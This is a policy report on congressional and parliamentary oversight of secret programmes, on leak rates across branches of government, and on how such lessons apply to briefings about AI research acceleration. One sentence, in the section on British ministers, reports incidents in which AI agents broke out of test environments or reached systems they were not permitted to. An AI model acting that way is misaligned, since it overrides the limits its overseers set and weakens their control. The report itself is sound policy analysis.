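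The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the CIA had actively avoided or impeded congressional oversight. It also concluded that the agency had given inaccurate information to the committee's leaders before September 2006 and to all its members afterwards. In additional views published by the committee, Rockefeller saw the same "active subversion of meaningful congressional oversight" in the surveillance programme.

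In its reply, the CIA (2013) denied resisting oversight or deliberately misrepresenting the programme. It admitted that some statements were "inaccurate, imprecise, or fell short of Agency tradecraft standards", but described these as limited in number. It mainly objected that the committee had interviewed none of the people involved, because of the criminal inquiry, and had wrongly said that the programme produced no unique intelligence. If the interrogations had worked, many of the statements the committee called false would have been true.

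The missing interviews are a weakness, especially for judging what officials intended. The dispute over intelligence matters less for the question of oversight, because some of the strongest evidence does not depend on it. Officials wrote in their own emails about waiting for Graham to leave and about placating Rockefeller, and the deleted sentence was about legality. Only one Republican senator voted to adopt the study, so the finding lacked the bipartisan support that would have made it harder to dismiss.

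The CIA misinformed its superiors as well as Congress, so limiting disclosure to the executive does not guarantee that the right people there know. The committee found that no CIA officer had briefed Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. By then the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 detainees known to have undergone them. According to a 2003 CIA email, the White House feared that Colin Powell, the secretary of state, would "blow his stack" if he learned what was happening.

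A briefing on AI acceleration could be inaccurate in similar ways. Officials who want to keep a developer's cooperation may present its safeguards too favourably, and those who want a larger budget may exaggerate the speed-up. The official giving the briefing may also just be repeating what the company said. Having staff who can read the measurements behind the summary would protect against these errors better than giving the summary alone to more people.

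### What a briefed member could do

A member who knew about either programme could question officials, raise objections with them and write letters. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who chaired the House committee, said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he said in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such private influence probably works best for members of the President's own party. The table shows what happened when members tried other steps.

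| Step | Who tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more information | Graham, late 2002 | The CIA waited until he had left the committee |
| Objecting in writing | Rockefeller, July 2003 | No reply |
| Asking for a committee investigation | Rockefeller and six other Democrats, March 2005 | The Republican majority did not agree to one |
| Asking the Senate for an independent commission | Levin and Rockefeller, November 2005 | Lost by 43 votes to 55 |
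| Demanding documents before passing a law | The full Senate committee, 2007 | The administration handed over the surveillance authorizations and legal opinions |

A single member needs colleagues' votes to issue a subpoena, cut a budget or open an investigation, and it is hard to win those votes without explaining what they are for. In 2005 Rockefeller could argue that the Senate needed an investigation, but he could not describe what he had heard about the interrogation techniques. He could have risked telling the rest of the committee, since no statute clearly forbade it, but that would have broken the conditions on which he was briefed.

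The one clear success came when the administration needed Congress to pass a law protecting phone and internet companies that had helped the NSA and were facing lawsuits. Rockefeller's committee insisted on seeing the documents that had authorized the programme. It got them on 9 October 2007 and approved a bill nine days later. The resulting FISA Amendments Act of 2008 gave the companies a route to immunity, strengthened the court's role and ordered the inspectors general to write their report. AI developers that share secrets with security agencies may one day want similar legal protection, and legislators would have most influence over the terms before granting it.

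Knowing about the interrogations also let Congress vote on them. In February 2008, about seventeen months after the full Senate committee's first briefing, the Senate joined the House in passing a bill that limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual. Bush vetoed the bill and the House failed to override him. The briefings therefore did not end the programme, but they forced him to defend it openly and gave voters a record of how their legislators had voted.

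Officials could also use briefings against the members who received them. Hayden, by then at the CIA, told foreign ambassadors that every member of the Senate committee was "fully briefed" and that "this is America's program", although several senators had written to him to object. In 2007 the Justice Department cited Senator John McCain's statements in a legal opinion defending the techniques, but did not mention that he had specifically objected to one of them, sleep deprivation.

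### The 2010 reforms

The disputes over both programmes led to several attempts to inform more members of Congress. In 2006 the Senate committee approved a proposal by Dianne Feinstein to notify every committee member of intelligence activities, or at least give each one a summary detailed enough "to assess the legality, benefits, costs, and advisability" of the activity. Opponents argued that this would increase tension between the branches. Bills containing the proposal failed to become law in 2006 and 2007.

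In 2009 the House committee proposed replacing the Gang of Eight procedure with rules written by the committees, under which the President could no longer have decided to limit a briefing. Barack Obama's administration threatened a veto, and the House accepted a milder Senate version. It became law in 2010 and added the present requirements for written reasons, a general description and a review within 180 days.

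The general description is a weaker version of Feinstein's summary, because it need not contain enough for members to judge whether the activity is legal. Written reasons are useful mainly to a later committee or court that wants to know what the President claimed at the time. They would not by themselves have resolved the dispute over Pelosi's briefing, because they explain why other members were left out and do not record what officials told those who were briefed.

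The 180-day rule would have made the secrecy about interrogation harder to maintain. The full committee was first briefed 1,440 days after the Senate leaders were. If the rule had applied from the leaders' first briefing, the President would have had to justify the limit on who was briefed in writing again after 180 days, in March 2003, and six more times before September 2006. Bush might have signed all seven statements, but each would have given someone in the White House an occasion to ask whether the reasons still held.

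It is less certain that the rule would have applied. The committee already knew about the 2001 authorization, so the question would have been whether the new techniques were a significant change that needed its own notice. The 2010 law lists factors the President must consider in deciding this, such as the risk to life, any expansion of existing authorities, and serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity became known. The techniques would probably have counted as a significant change under these factors.

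The reforms would have had much less effect on the NSA programme, because they cover only covert action and the administration treated the programme as intelligence collection. For the same reason, they would not apply to most disclosures of AI acceleration. Congress could adopt similar rules for those disclosures, with a period shorter than 180 days if research is moving quickly, and also require an agreed record of each briefing.

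### Expertise and electoral incentives

In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that Congress is itself to blame for much of the weakness of intelligence oversight. Few legislators arrive with relevant experience, the subject takes years to learn, and term limits have often moved members off the committees once they had learned it. Members also have little electoral reason to learn it, because intelligence brings few benefits to their districts, secrecy prevents them from claiming credit, and fewer interest groups supply information than in fields like farming or banking. If she is right, briefing 48 members instead of eight may do little to improve oversight, because the additional members may not know what to ask.

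The record gives her some support. Roberts and Rockefeller had each served only two years on the Senate committee before taking over its leadership in 2003, and within months they were hearing about two of the most legally complicated programmes in the agencies' history. Full access did not always produce strong opposition either. In 2010 and 2011, the committee's leaders invited all senators to read a classified document on how the government was using Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Senate extended the power both times, the second time by 72 votes to 23, with only two of the committee's fifteen members voting against.

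That vote can also be read as informed consent. Members could find out what the power was for, and most apparently approved of it. Oversight can be worthwhile even when it ends in approval. But the public could not judge whether the senators had examined the programme carefully or merely deferred to the NSA, which is Sagar's objection to secret oversight. After Snowden's leaks made the collection public in 2013, Obama said he would end the programme in its existing form, so public knowledge changed the politics in a way that secret briefings had not.

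Legislatures can build some expertise through their rules. In December 2004 the Senate abolished the eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee, and let each member choose a staff member for the committee. Committee staff had already proved useful in early 2002, when they questioned the CIA about the lack of legal review of its new detention powers. A CIA lawyer told them that the discussion was "the only peer review" the agency's lawyers had engaged in on the subject, and that it had helped them understand what they could lawfully do. When only a few members are notified, they usually lose this help from staff. Zegart's point about expertise is therefore a stronger argument against briefing eight people alone than against briefing a committee with its own specialists.

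The executive also had less expertise than its secrecy implied. The CIA conceded that it had lacked the core competencies to run a detention programme and had never carried out a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether its interrogation techniques worked. Similarly, an agency that receives a report on AI acceleration may have excellent codebreakers but not know how to judge a claim about research productivity. Legislators would have to hire or borrow people who could, and the agency might have to do the same.

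Electoral incentives are harder to fix. Members became much more active once the programmes were public, and the party out of the White House applied most of the pressure for an investigation. Partisan motives can produce useful questions, as they did in 2005, but the majority can also block the answers for partisan reasons. AI may give legislators stronger reasons to pay attention than intelligence does, because it affects jobs and businesses in their districts, and companies, unions and researchers have reasons to lobby them. But a member who learns in a secret briefing that AI research has tripled in speed still cannot tell voters or take credit for having asked.

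## How often Congress leaks, compared with the executive

Officials who told only a few members of Congress about the surveillance and interrogation programmes said they were trying to prevent leaks. Trump gave the same reason for not warning Congress about the Venezuela raid. The few existing counts suggest that most press leaks come from the executive branch. They are much weaker evidence on whether a particular legislator is more likely to talk than a particular official, which is what matters when very few people know a secret.

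### The counts

In the best-known count, the Senate Intelligence Committee found 147 separate disclosures of classified information in the country's eight leading newspapers in the first six months of 1986. It attributed 9% of them, or about 13, to Congress. The committee had never published the study, so Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, took these figures from a July 1987 Washington Post article.

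Without the study, outsiders cannot check how the committee decided where each story came from. Newspapers usually attribute such stories to unnamed officials, sometimes in deliberately vague terms. The committee also had an interest in a low figure for Congress. *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (Engelberg, 1986) reported that its Republican chairman, Dave Durenberger, said in April 1986 that executive officials were largely to blame for leaks. Durenberger was criticizing a president of his own party, so partisanship probably wasn't his motive, but he was defending his committee's reputation and his own. The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Security Leaks Criticized* reported that unnamed intelligence officials had suggested that turmoil in his private life was affecting his oversight work.

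Even if the 9% is right, it doesn't mean that a legislator is safer to brief than an official. Thirteen leaks in six months is one for every 41 of the 535 members of Congress. If the executive was behind all the other 134, its rate depends on whom one counts. About 4.86 million people had access to government secrets in 2011, according to The Washington Times (2012). In a group of that size, 134 leaks would be one for every 36,000 people, far below the rate for Congress. But most people with a clearance never meet a reporter. In 1971, Max Frankel of The New York Times described a trade in secrets between a small corps of reporters and "a few hundred American officials". If there were 500 such officials, 134 leaks would be more than one for every four of them, which is a higher rate than that of legislators.

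Congress is better compared with senior officials, who would otherwise hear a developer's news without any legislator present. Senior officials also seem to do most of the leaking. Pozen, who interviewed about two dozen current and former officials and requested leak records from a dozen agencies, reports that journalists and insiders widely agree on this. Political appointees know reporters and can gain from a story, while career staff have little to gain and could lose their jobs.

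A Harvard survey from the mid-1980s points the same way. It was sent to hundreds of current and former senior officials, and 42% of those who replied said they had at least once felt it appropriate to leak information to the press. The researchers thought the true figure was higher. However, only half of the people they approached replied, a few of them were members of Congress, and the question was not limited to classified information.

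### What people who know both branches say

L. Britt Snider interviewed more than 50 legislators, congressional staff and executive officials for *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers*, a CIA study published in 1997. He concluded that Congress had generally been willing to protect the intelligence it received, and that no lapse had been serious enough to fundamentally change its relationship with the intelligence agencies. Snider had worked for the Senate committee himself, and readers cannot weigh the individual opinions because nearly all the interviews were off the record. Still, the CIA's own history centre published the study, and it had little reason to flatter Congress.

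Later writers often rely on the same few sources. Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress is considered to have a reliable record of not leaking, citing Snider and a Congressional Research Service report (*Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser*, 2008). She added that legislators have a political reason to keep quiet, because the executive will blame them for any leak. This incentive is plausible for a committee as a whole, but weaker for a single member who expects to remain anonymous.

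Pozen considers a 2011 study by the legal scholar Kathleen Clark the most careful work on leaks from Congress, although it consists of anecdotes. Clark found that Congress had sometimes given classified information to the media, but far less often than the executive had. Members were also much more likely than their staff to reveal it. If Clark is right, officials who brief members but bar their staff are excluding the more discreet group.

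Many officials are more critical of Congress. A departmental press officer in the 1980s said his colleagues assumed that anything they gave Congress would leak. Pozen finds it plausible that members are a significant secondary source of leaks, but warns that officials who say so may be drawing attention away from their own leaks.

### Why investigators trace so few leaks

All of these judgments are less certain because investigators do not regularly find out who leaked. The FBI identified 14 suspects in intelligence leaks over about five years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010). Agencies reported an average of 39 leaks a year to the Justice Department between 2009 and 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). If they had reported leaks at that rate in the earlier period too, the FBI would have identified about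 one suspect for every 14 reports, and agencies do not report every leak.

Prosecutions are rarer still. Between 1917, when Congress passed the Espionage Act, and 2013, the federal government brought roughly a dozen cases over leaks to the media. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to find and that a trial could expose more secrets. Pozen argues that senior officials also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Officials can anonymously test a policy, explain a secret operation or undermine a rival, and they benefit from the difficulty of telling authorized disclosures from unauthorized ones. Pozen calls the many cases in between "pleaks", a cross between plants and leaks.

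Stories planted by the White House complicate any comparison between the branches. An administration could fairly argue that the people responsible for a secret weighed the risks before releasing it, as a senator who talks to a reporter has not, provided the White House had consulted the agency whose sources were at risk. It does not always do so. The Intercept (2016) published the recollections of an analyst named Maklowski, who had followed a Polish sale of a military helicopter to Nicaragua through intercepted communications. She guessed that Ronald Reagan's White House had given the intercepts to the press, without asking or disguising them, to help win support in Congress for the Contras. The Washington Post's story cited "government officials with access to the latest intelligence reports", which fits her guess but doesn't prove it.

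The content of a leak is a poor guide to its source when many people have read the same document. A former CIA official told The Intercept (2021) that so many other agencies use the CIA's reports in their work that a leak from elsewhere can look like one from the CIA. A similar problem arises when both branches have the information. In March 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told senators that a new Soviet missile could let Moscow destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike. A few days later, The New York Times had the conclusions of a secret estimate that contradicted him. As Snider recounts, officials had already briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on that estimate, so the leaker could have come from either branch.

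### Accusations against Congress in the 1980s

Most of the familiar stories about leaks by legislators date from the Reagan years, when Congress and the White House were fighting over covert action. *Congress Is Crippling the CIA* (Evans and Novak, 1986) accused legislators of leaking "too many vital secrets". It opened with a visit Senator Patrick Leahy, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made to CIA headquarters at five in the morning in October 1985. American fighters had just forced down an airliner carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, with the help of intercepted Egyptian communications.

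Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, made a similar accusation in televised testimony in July 1987. He defended having withheld information from Congress, and said that legislators' disclosures about the *Achille Lauro* operation had seriously damaged American intelligence. Newsweek, which had published details of the operation, responded that its source had been North himself. Reporters almost never name a confidential source, so it is unusually clear in this case where the leak came from.

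Leahy did commit a different kind of breach. In July 1987 he admitted that he had let a television reporter look at a draft of the committee's report on the Iran affair, and that he had left the committee because of it. The draft was unclassified, but the committee had voted not to release it. The precedent is still uncomfortable for a developer worried about commercial secrets, since a company's information might be confidential without being classified.

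In 1988, the press got news of Reagan's order for covert action against the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega soon after the Senate committee learned of it. A White House aide told Time that "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". The committee's Democratic chairman, David Boren, and its senior Republican, William Cohen, replied that reporters had been calling them before the committee's briefing. They accused the administration of leaking the story so that Congress would take the blame. Editors at The Washington Post said they had heard about the briefing and then got the story from sources in both branches.

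The executive also had plenty of leaks. Time's *Shifting the Attack on Leaks* mentions satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier that reached a British defence magazine, and a senior Pentagon official who lost his job over an alleged leak about missiles for anti-communist rebels. In October 1986 a Senate committee report described leaks and authorized disclosures by the administration as "so commonplace as to imperil" sensitive matters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The committee had worked on the review with the administration for 16 months, so its judgment carries more weight than Durenberger's remarks in April.

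### Members who disclosed secrets

In March 1995, Representative Robert Torricelli, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, revealed that the CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel whom he linked to the killings of an American innkeeper and a guerrilla married to an American lawyer. Torricelli spoke under his own name, so this would not be a leak by Pozen's definition, which requires the source to expect anonymity. The House ethics committee examined his conduct but did not punish him, and the CIA later dismissed two officers over the affair. Torricelli made the disclosure to expose what he considered misconduct, and fear of such disclosures may be one reason agencies want to limit how many legislators they brief.

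A case from June 2002 is more damaging to Congress. Hayden, then the NSA's director, told a closed session of the congressional inquiry into the 11 September attacks, attended by several dozen people, about two messages that the agency had intercepted the day before the attacks and translated only afterwards. CNN reported their wording within hours, and the inquiry's leaders asked the FBI to investigate. Press reports in 2004 said that investigators had identified Senator Richard Shelby as a source, which he denied. The Justice Department brought no charges, and the Senate ethics committee closed its case in 2005 without action. Because the wording came out so quickly, someone at or close to the session probably talked.

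Legislators have also used secrets to win arguments, as officials do. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, Republican congressional leaders told reporters that a classified Pentagon assessment showed he had endangered American troops. Most of the resulting news stories appeared before the Pentagon cleared the figure they used, according to Techdirt's *Congress Eagerly Leaked Classified Information To Try To Discredit Snowden* (2015). A member of Congress who wanted tighter rules on AI or more money for it might be just as tempted to quote a secret figure on AI acceleration.

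### Leaks from inside the executive

The largest known leaks of this century did not involve legislators. Snowden was an NSA contractor. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. Both men could reach far more secrets than their work required. That risk grows with the size of an agency's computer network, and briefing more senators does not increase it.

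Senior executive officials can be careless too. In March 2025 the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, accidentally added the editor of The Atlantic to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then posted the timing of upcoming air strikes on Yemen there. If a legislator had done this, people would probably cite it as the standard argument against briefing Congress.

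The NSA surveillance programme is a useful test of whether Congress leaks, because a few members knew about it for four years before it became public. The New York Times attributed its 2005 story to nearly a dozen current and former officials. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, said in 2008 that he had called the newspaper about the programme because he doubted it was legal. Prosecutors eventually dropped their investigation of him. There is no public evidence that any of the briefed legislators was a source, and one of them, Senator Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney instead of going to the press. A more open process might have given Tamm less reason to contact a reporter.

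### Leaks as a reason for telling Congress less

Presidents have responded to leaks by restricting briefings to Congress before anyone has found the leaker. In October 2001 The Washington Post reported what intelligence officials had told legislators about the likelihood of another terrorist attack. Bush ordered several departments to give sensitive briefings only to the Gang of Eight, then relaxed the order within days after committee chairs objected. He had authorized the NSA programme the day before he signed the order, so he was limiting what legislators were told while expanding the executive's powers.

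Director of National Intelligence John Ratcliffe also cited leaks in 2020 when he replaced in-person briefings to Congress on election interference with written reports, which protected officials from follow-up questions. The Cipher Brief's *Dead Drop* pointed out that members could leak a document as easily as an oral briefing.

In June 2025, after the American strikes on Iran, journalists obtained a preliminary intelligence assessment that found less damage to Iranian nuclear sites than Trump had claimed. In response, the White House planned to share less classified information with Congress, and an official announced "a war on leakers", according to Newser's *After Leak, Administration to Tell Congress Less* (2025). NOTUS reported that Hegseth announced a criminal investigation the same day, so the administration chose to restrict what it shared with Congress before investigators could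 have known which branch the leak came from. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, did not support the plan.

Representative Jim Himes called both the leak and the plan unacceptable, according to Truthout. Senator Dick Durbin thought the White House was acting out of embarrassment. Durbin's explanation is partisan, but the assessment did contradict the President, and an administration has more reason to blame Congress for a leak that embarrasses it than for one that helps it. Officials might react the same way if someone leaked that a developer's research was moving much faster than the government had admitted.

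### Clearances and staff

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see secrets, because voters elected them. The executive investigates its own employees' debts, foreign contacts and past conduct before giving them access. Kitrosser explains that if the executive granted clearances to legislators, it could exclude its critics, and if a congressional office did, the majority might exclude its opponents.

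The House and Senate have different rules for protecting classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), every House member and employee must swear, before seeing any classified information, not to disclose it without authorization. Senators don't have to take such an oath, but cleared Senate staff must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The House oath mentions only classified information, so if a developer gave a committee a confidential report that no agency had classified, the committee would need a separate confidentiality rule.

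Staff generally need a clearance at the level of the material, and each member can have only two cleared people in a personal office, with a few exceptions in the Senate. House members' personal staff cannot get access to the compartmented information that covers many intelligence sources and methods. The House also gives no interim clearances, so a representative who learned of a sudden acceleration in AI research could not quickly hire an expert and bring them to a briefing. Committees are less restricted. Their chairs decide which positions need clearances, so a committee could clear its experts beforehand.

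The intelligence committees can be strict with former staff. Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate committee, gave an interview about how the committee worked and submitted it for review before publication. According to Point of Order's *Congressional Release of Classified Information and the Speech or Debate Clause*, the committee treated the whole interview as a breach of her nondisclosure agreement, although the website that interviewed her said it contained only general information. Such caution makes leaks by staff less likely, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge whether secret oversight works.

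### Foreign intelligence services

Counts of leaks to newspapers don't measure losses to foreign spies. The government can see when a newspaper publishes a secret, but a foreign intelligence service that learned of an AI breakthrough would keep quiet about it. Members of Congress are attractive targets because they travel, meet foreign officials and depend on donors and staff. The executive has the same weakness on a larger scale, and the best-documented spies have mostly been people it gave access to secrets, as on the atomic bomb project.

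Hackers have broken into computer systems in both branches. Representative Frank Wolf said in 2008 that attackers in China had broken into computers in his office in 2006. In 2015 the executive branch's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Those records, from the system for vetting people who handle secrets, held personal details that a foreign intelligence service could use to recruit or blackmail someone.

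If members follow the rules, a stolen office email account should not contain a classified briefing. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House allows Top Secret material to be kept only in certified secure rooms, and that the Senate bans it from personal offices. Capitol security staff can check for listening devices before a sensitive meeting. These precautions protect documents and conversations in the room, but not what a member later says on an ordinary phone. POGO's *Need for Expanded Clearances for Congressional Staffers* recommended giving cleared congressional staff counterintelligence training like that of the agencies. Legislators would benefit from it too.

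### Immunity for members' speech

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause bars anyone outside Congress from questioning members about what they say in either chamber. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put most of the study into the public record. The next year the Supreme Court held that he and an aide who had helped him were immune for doing so, but that the immunity did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher.

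A member could therefore read a developer's secret speed-up figure aloud on the House floor without fear of prosecution or a lawsuit from the company, though the chamber could still punish or even expel the member. But an opinion article in The Washington Times (2020) argues that members who privately leak to a reporter can be prosecuted like anyone else, because leaking is no part of legislating. The Supreme Court's ruling on Gravel's publishing deal supports that view.

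Just Security adds that either chamber as a whole can release classified information over the President's objection, although both have made the procedure difficult. Immunity makes disclosure in the chamber harder to deter, which is a drawback of briefing legislators, but it also gives them a lawful way to object that officials such as Tamm did not have. Since prosecutors rarely bring charges over leaks to the press, the practical difference in deterrence between a senator and a senior official may be smaller than the legal difference.

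### How much risk eight legislators add

How much telling more people raises the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many already know. Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year. The chance that all *n* people stay silent is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.5% and 500 insiders know, the chance of a leak within a year is about 92%. Adding eight legislators who are each ten times as likely to leak, at 5% a year, raises it only to about 95%. But if only 50 insiders know, the chance without legislators is 22%, and the same eight raise it to 48%. The table also covers full intelligence committees with 48 members, and legislators who are no more likely to leak than insiders.

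| Legislators told | Yearly chance that each legislator leaks | Chance of a leak with 50 insiders | Chance of a leak with 500 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | 92% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 25% | 92% |
| 8 | 5% | 48% | 95% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 39% | 94% |
| 48 | 5% | 93% | 99% |

The rates are invented, because the evidence is too thin to estimate them. The formula also assumes that each person decides independently. Leaks actually cluster, because a political fight gives many people a reason to talk at once, which makes the chance of at least one leak lower than the formula gives. But briefing Congress might make insiders more likely to leak, because they could expect legislators to take the blame, as Boren and Cohen said had happened over Noriega.

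The added risk also depends on how long a secret has to last. With 50 insiders, the eight leakier legislators would add less than one percentage point to the risk of a leak over a single week. The risk they add builds up only over months or years.

The argument from leaks is therefore strongest for a secret that few people know and that must be kept for a long time. A developer's newest training method might be one, if only a few dozen researchers understand it. The pace of research is harder to keep secret, because hundreds of employees would notice if their laboratory's work had sped up threefold, and most of them have never held a government clearance. If the company had also told several agencies, briefing eight legislators would add little to the chance of the figure leaking.

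## Secret briefings to parliamentary committees in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands each let a few legislators hear intelligence secrets, but they choose those legislators differently. Britain's prime minister nominates a small committee, the German parliament elects a panel with strong legal powers, and Dutch party leaders are briefed because of the office they hold. The German and Dutch parliaments both dealt with leaks after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures, and investigators in neither country appear to have publicly identified the leakers.

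### Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and the two houses appoint them. Ministers cannot be members. The members choose their own chair, and can do so against the prime minister's wishes. In July 2020 they passed over Boris Johnson's preferred candidate, Chris Grayling, and elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis. The party then expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group.

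Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee come under the same part of the Official Secrets Act 1989 as intelligence officers, so a member who reveals what the committee has heard can commit a crime even if the disclosure does no provable damage. There appears to be no public record of a serious leak from the committee. However, in one of the committee's *Statements*, from June 2018, its chairman Dominic Grieve accused the government of briefing journalists on two unpublished reports "so as to draw the sting".

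The committee can require the bodies it oversees to provide information on everything except current operations, which it can examine only if ministers agree. A secretary of state can also withhold "sensitive information", which covers sources, methods and particular operations, and anything from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure. The *Justice and Security Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* call the power "widely drawn" but say ministers are expected to use it sparingly.

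The committee's work on the mistreatment of detainees shows how much its findings depend on access to documents and witnesses. In 2007 it found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in America's secret transfers of terrorism suspects. In 2018, after seeing far more documents, it counted 232 cases in which British personnel had passed questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated. It ended that inquiry early because Theresa May's government would not let it question officers who had been junior at the time. The Institute for Government notes that the committee relies on the government for its information.

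British intelligence agencies can ask Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to cut passages from its reports. If the committee refuses and an agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The committee can give Parliament a report only once the prime minister is satisfied that it contains nothing harmful to the agencies' work, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). Asterisks show readers where passages have been cut.

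The prime minister also influences when a report appears. Johnson received the committee's report on Russia in October 2019, but the committee could not publish it until July 2020, after a general election. Some reports never become public. Starmer (2026) told Parliament in *Intelligence and Security Committee* that he had received a closed report on cloud technologies in January and that the government had sent a closed reply in March.

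These inquiries would be far too slow to keep up with AI acceleration. The committee opened its cloud inquiry in May 2021, more than four and a half years before Starmer received the report. Its inquiries into China and international partnerships each took more than four years to reach publication. The quarterly reports it gets from the organizations it oversees would be a more practical way to tell it about a sudden change in the pace of AI research.

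### Staff, money and independence

The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, employs the staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee and sets its budget, even though the committee oversees parts of the department. In 2013 the committee had an allocation of 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million, while annual spending by the organizations the committee oversees had grown by £3 billion since 2014. The committee said that these problems, together with gaps in its remit, had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions. It also said it had too few posts to bring in subject experts.

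An election can leave a country with no committee to brief. Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee lost their seats on it when Parliament dissolved on 30 May 2024, and the committee did not exist again until 16 December, 200 days later. If a developer had reported a threefold speed-up in its research at the start of that gap, it would have made as much progress by the end as it used to make in 600 days.

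Relations have improved since then. In July 2025 the committee met Starmer, its first meeting with a prime minister in over ten years, and he promised to work with it on its independence and remit, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2025). In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money and staff the committee had asked for (Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*). When a member of Parliament asked whether the committee would get powers to summon witnesses and punish officials who mislead it, Jarvis defended the access that the 2013 act was meant to provide (Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*).

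In February 2026, Parliament gave the Intelligence and Security Committee the unusual job of deciding which government papers about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington had to be withheld to protect national security or international relations. The House of Commons had demanded the papers. According to the committee's *Press Notice* (2026), the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, missed the first meeting about the job, but the two sides agreed a procedure within a month. On 5 March, the committee examined one document and ordered the cut that the government had proposed, as its *Press Notice* (2026) records. A committee could likewise read all of a developer's report and decide how much the rest of Parliament may see.

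### Who oversees the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The institute is probably outside the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit. A memorandum with the prime minister lists the bodies that the committee oversees, and the list on the committee's website in March 2026 did not include the institute. In July the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office. The move may not bring it within the committee's remit, because the committee oversees only the Cabinet Office's intelligence and national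 security staff. Even when a unit that screens foreign investments moved into that part of the Cabinet Office, an ordinary business committee continued to oversee it.

The committee maintains that it should oversee all of the government's intelligence and security activities, whether or not the memorandum lists them. The institute works with "the national security community" (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), which gives the committee an argument for including it. The committee could also ask GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, what it has learned from the institute, since the memorandum lists GCHQ.

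The committee has published little about AI. Its December 2025 annual report has one paragraph on the subject, in a summary of the agencies' threat assessment, which says that states and criminals already use AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. The committee does not appear to have published anything in 2025 or 2026 about AI speeding up AI research.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, an ordinary select committee of the House of Commons, has done much more. In October 2026 it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, and then the institute, in a session that anyone can watch online, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The following month, its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed insufficient controls on internal deployment among ten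 gaps in British AI safety rules. But select committees lack the secure systems and vetted staff to handle classified material routinely, so the committee studying AI closely is not the one that can read secrets about it.

Ministers can also make information public. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave both houses a written account of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments or reached systems they were not supposed to (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). He reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. He did not say how much AI was speeding up research, but a minister could publish a figure for that in the same way.

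### Germany's control panel and the NSA inquiry

The Bundestag, the German parliament, elects its Parliamentary Control Panel from among its own members. The panel had nine members during the NSA inquiry. The government must tell the panel about the general work of the three federal intelligence services and about events of particular importance. The panel can demand files, question staff and enter the services' premises. The government can refuse for compelling reasons, such as protecting access to intelligence, or to protect the core of its own decision-making.

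Members must keep what they hear secret, but two thirds of those present can vote to allow public comment on a particular event. The German chancellor, unlike the British prime minister, has no power to stop them. The majority can still keep critics out, because a candidate needs votes from more than half of all Bundestag members. In 2025 the candidates of two opposition parties, the AfD and The Left, did not get enough votes.

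The panel's rights did not help much when the services failed to report something important. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had searched communications using terms supplied by the NSA, some of which targeted European governments and companies. The panel learned of this only in 2015, although BND staff had noticed suspicious terms years earlier.

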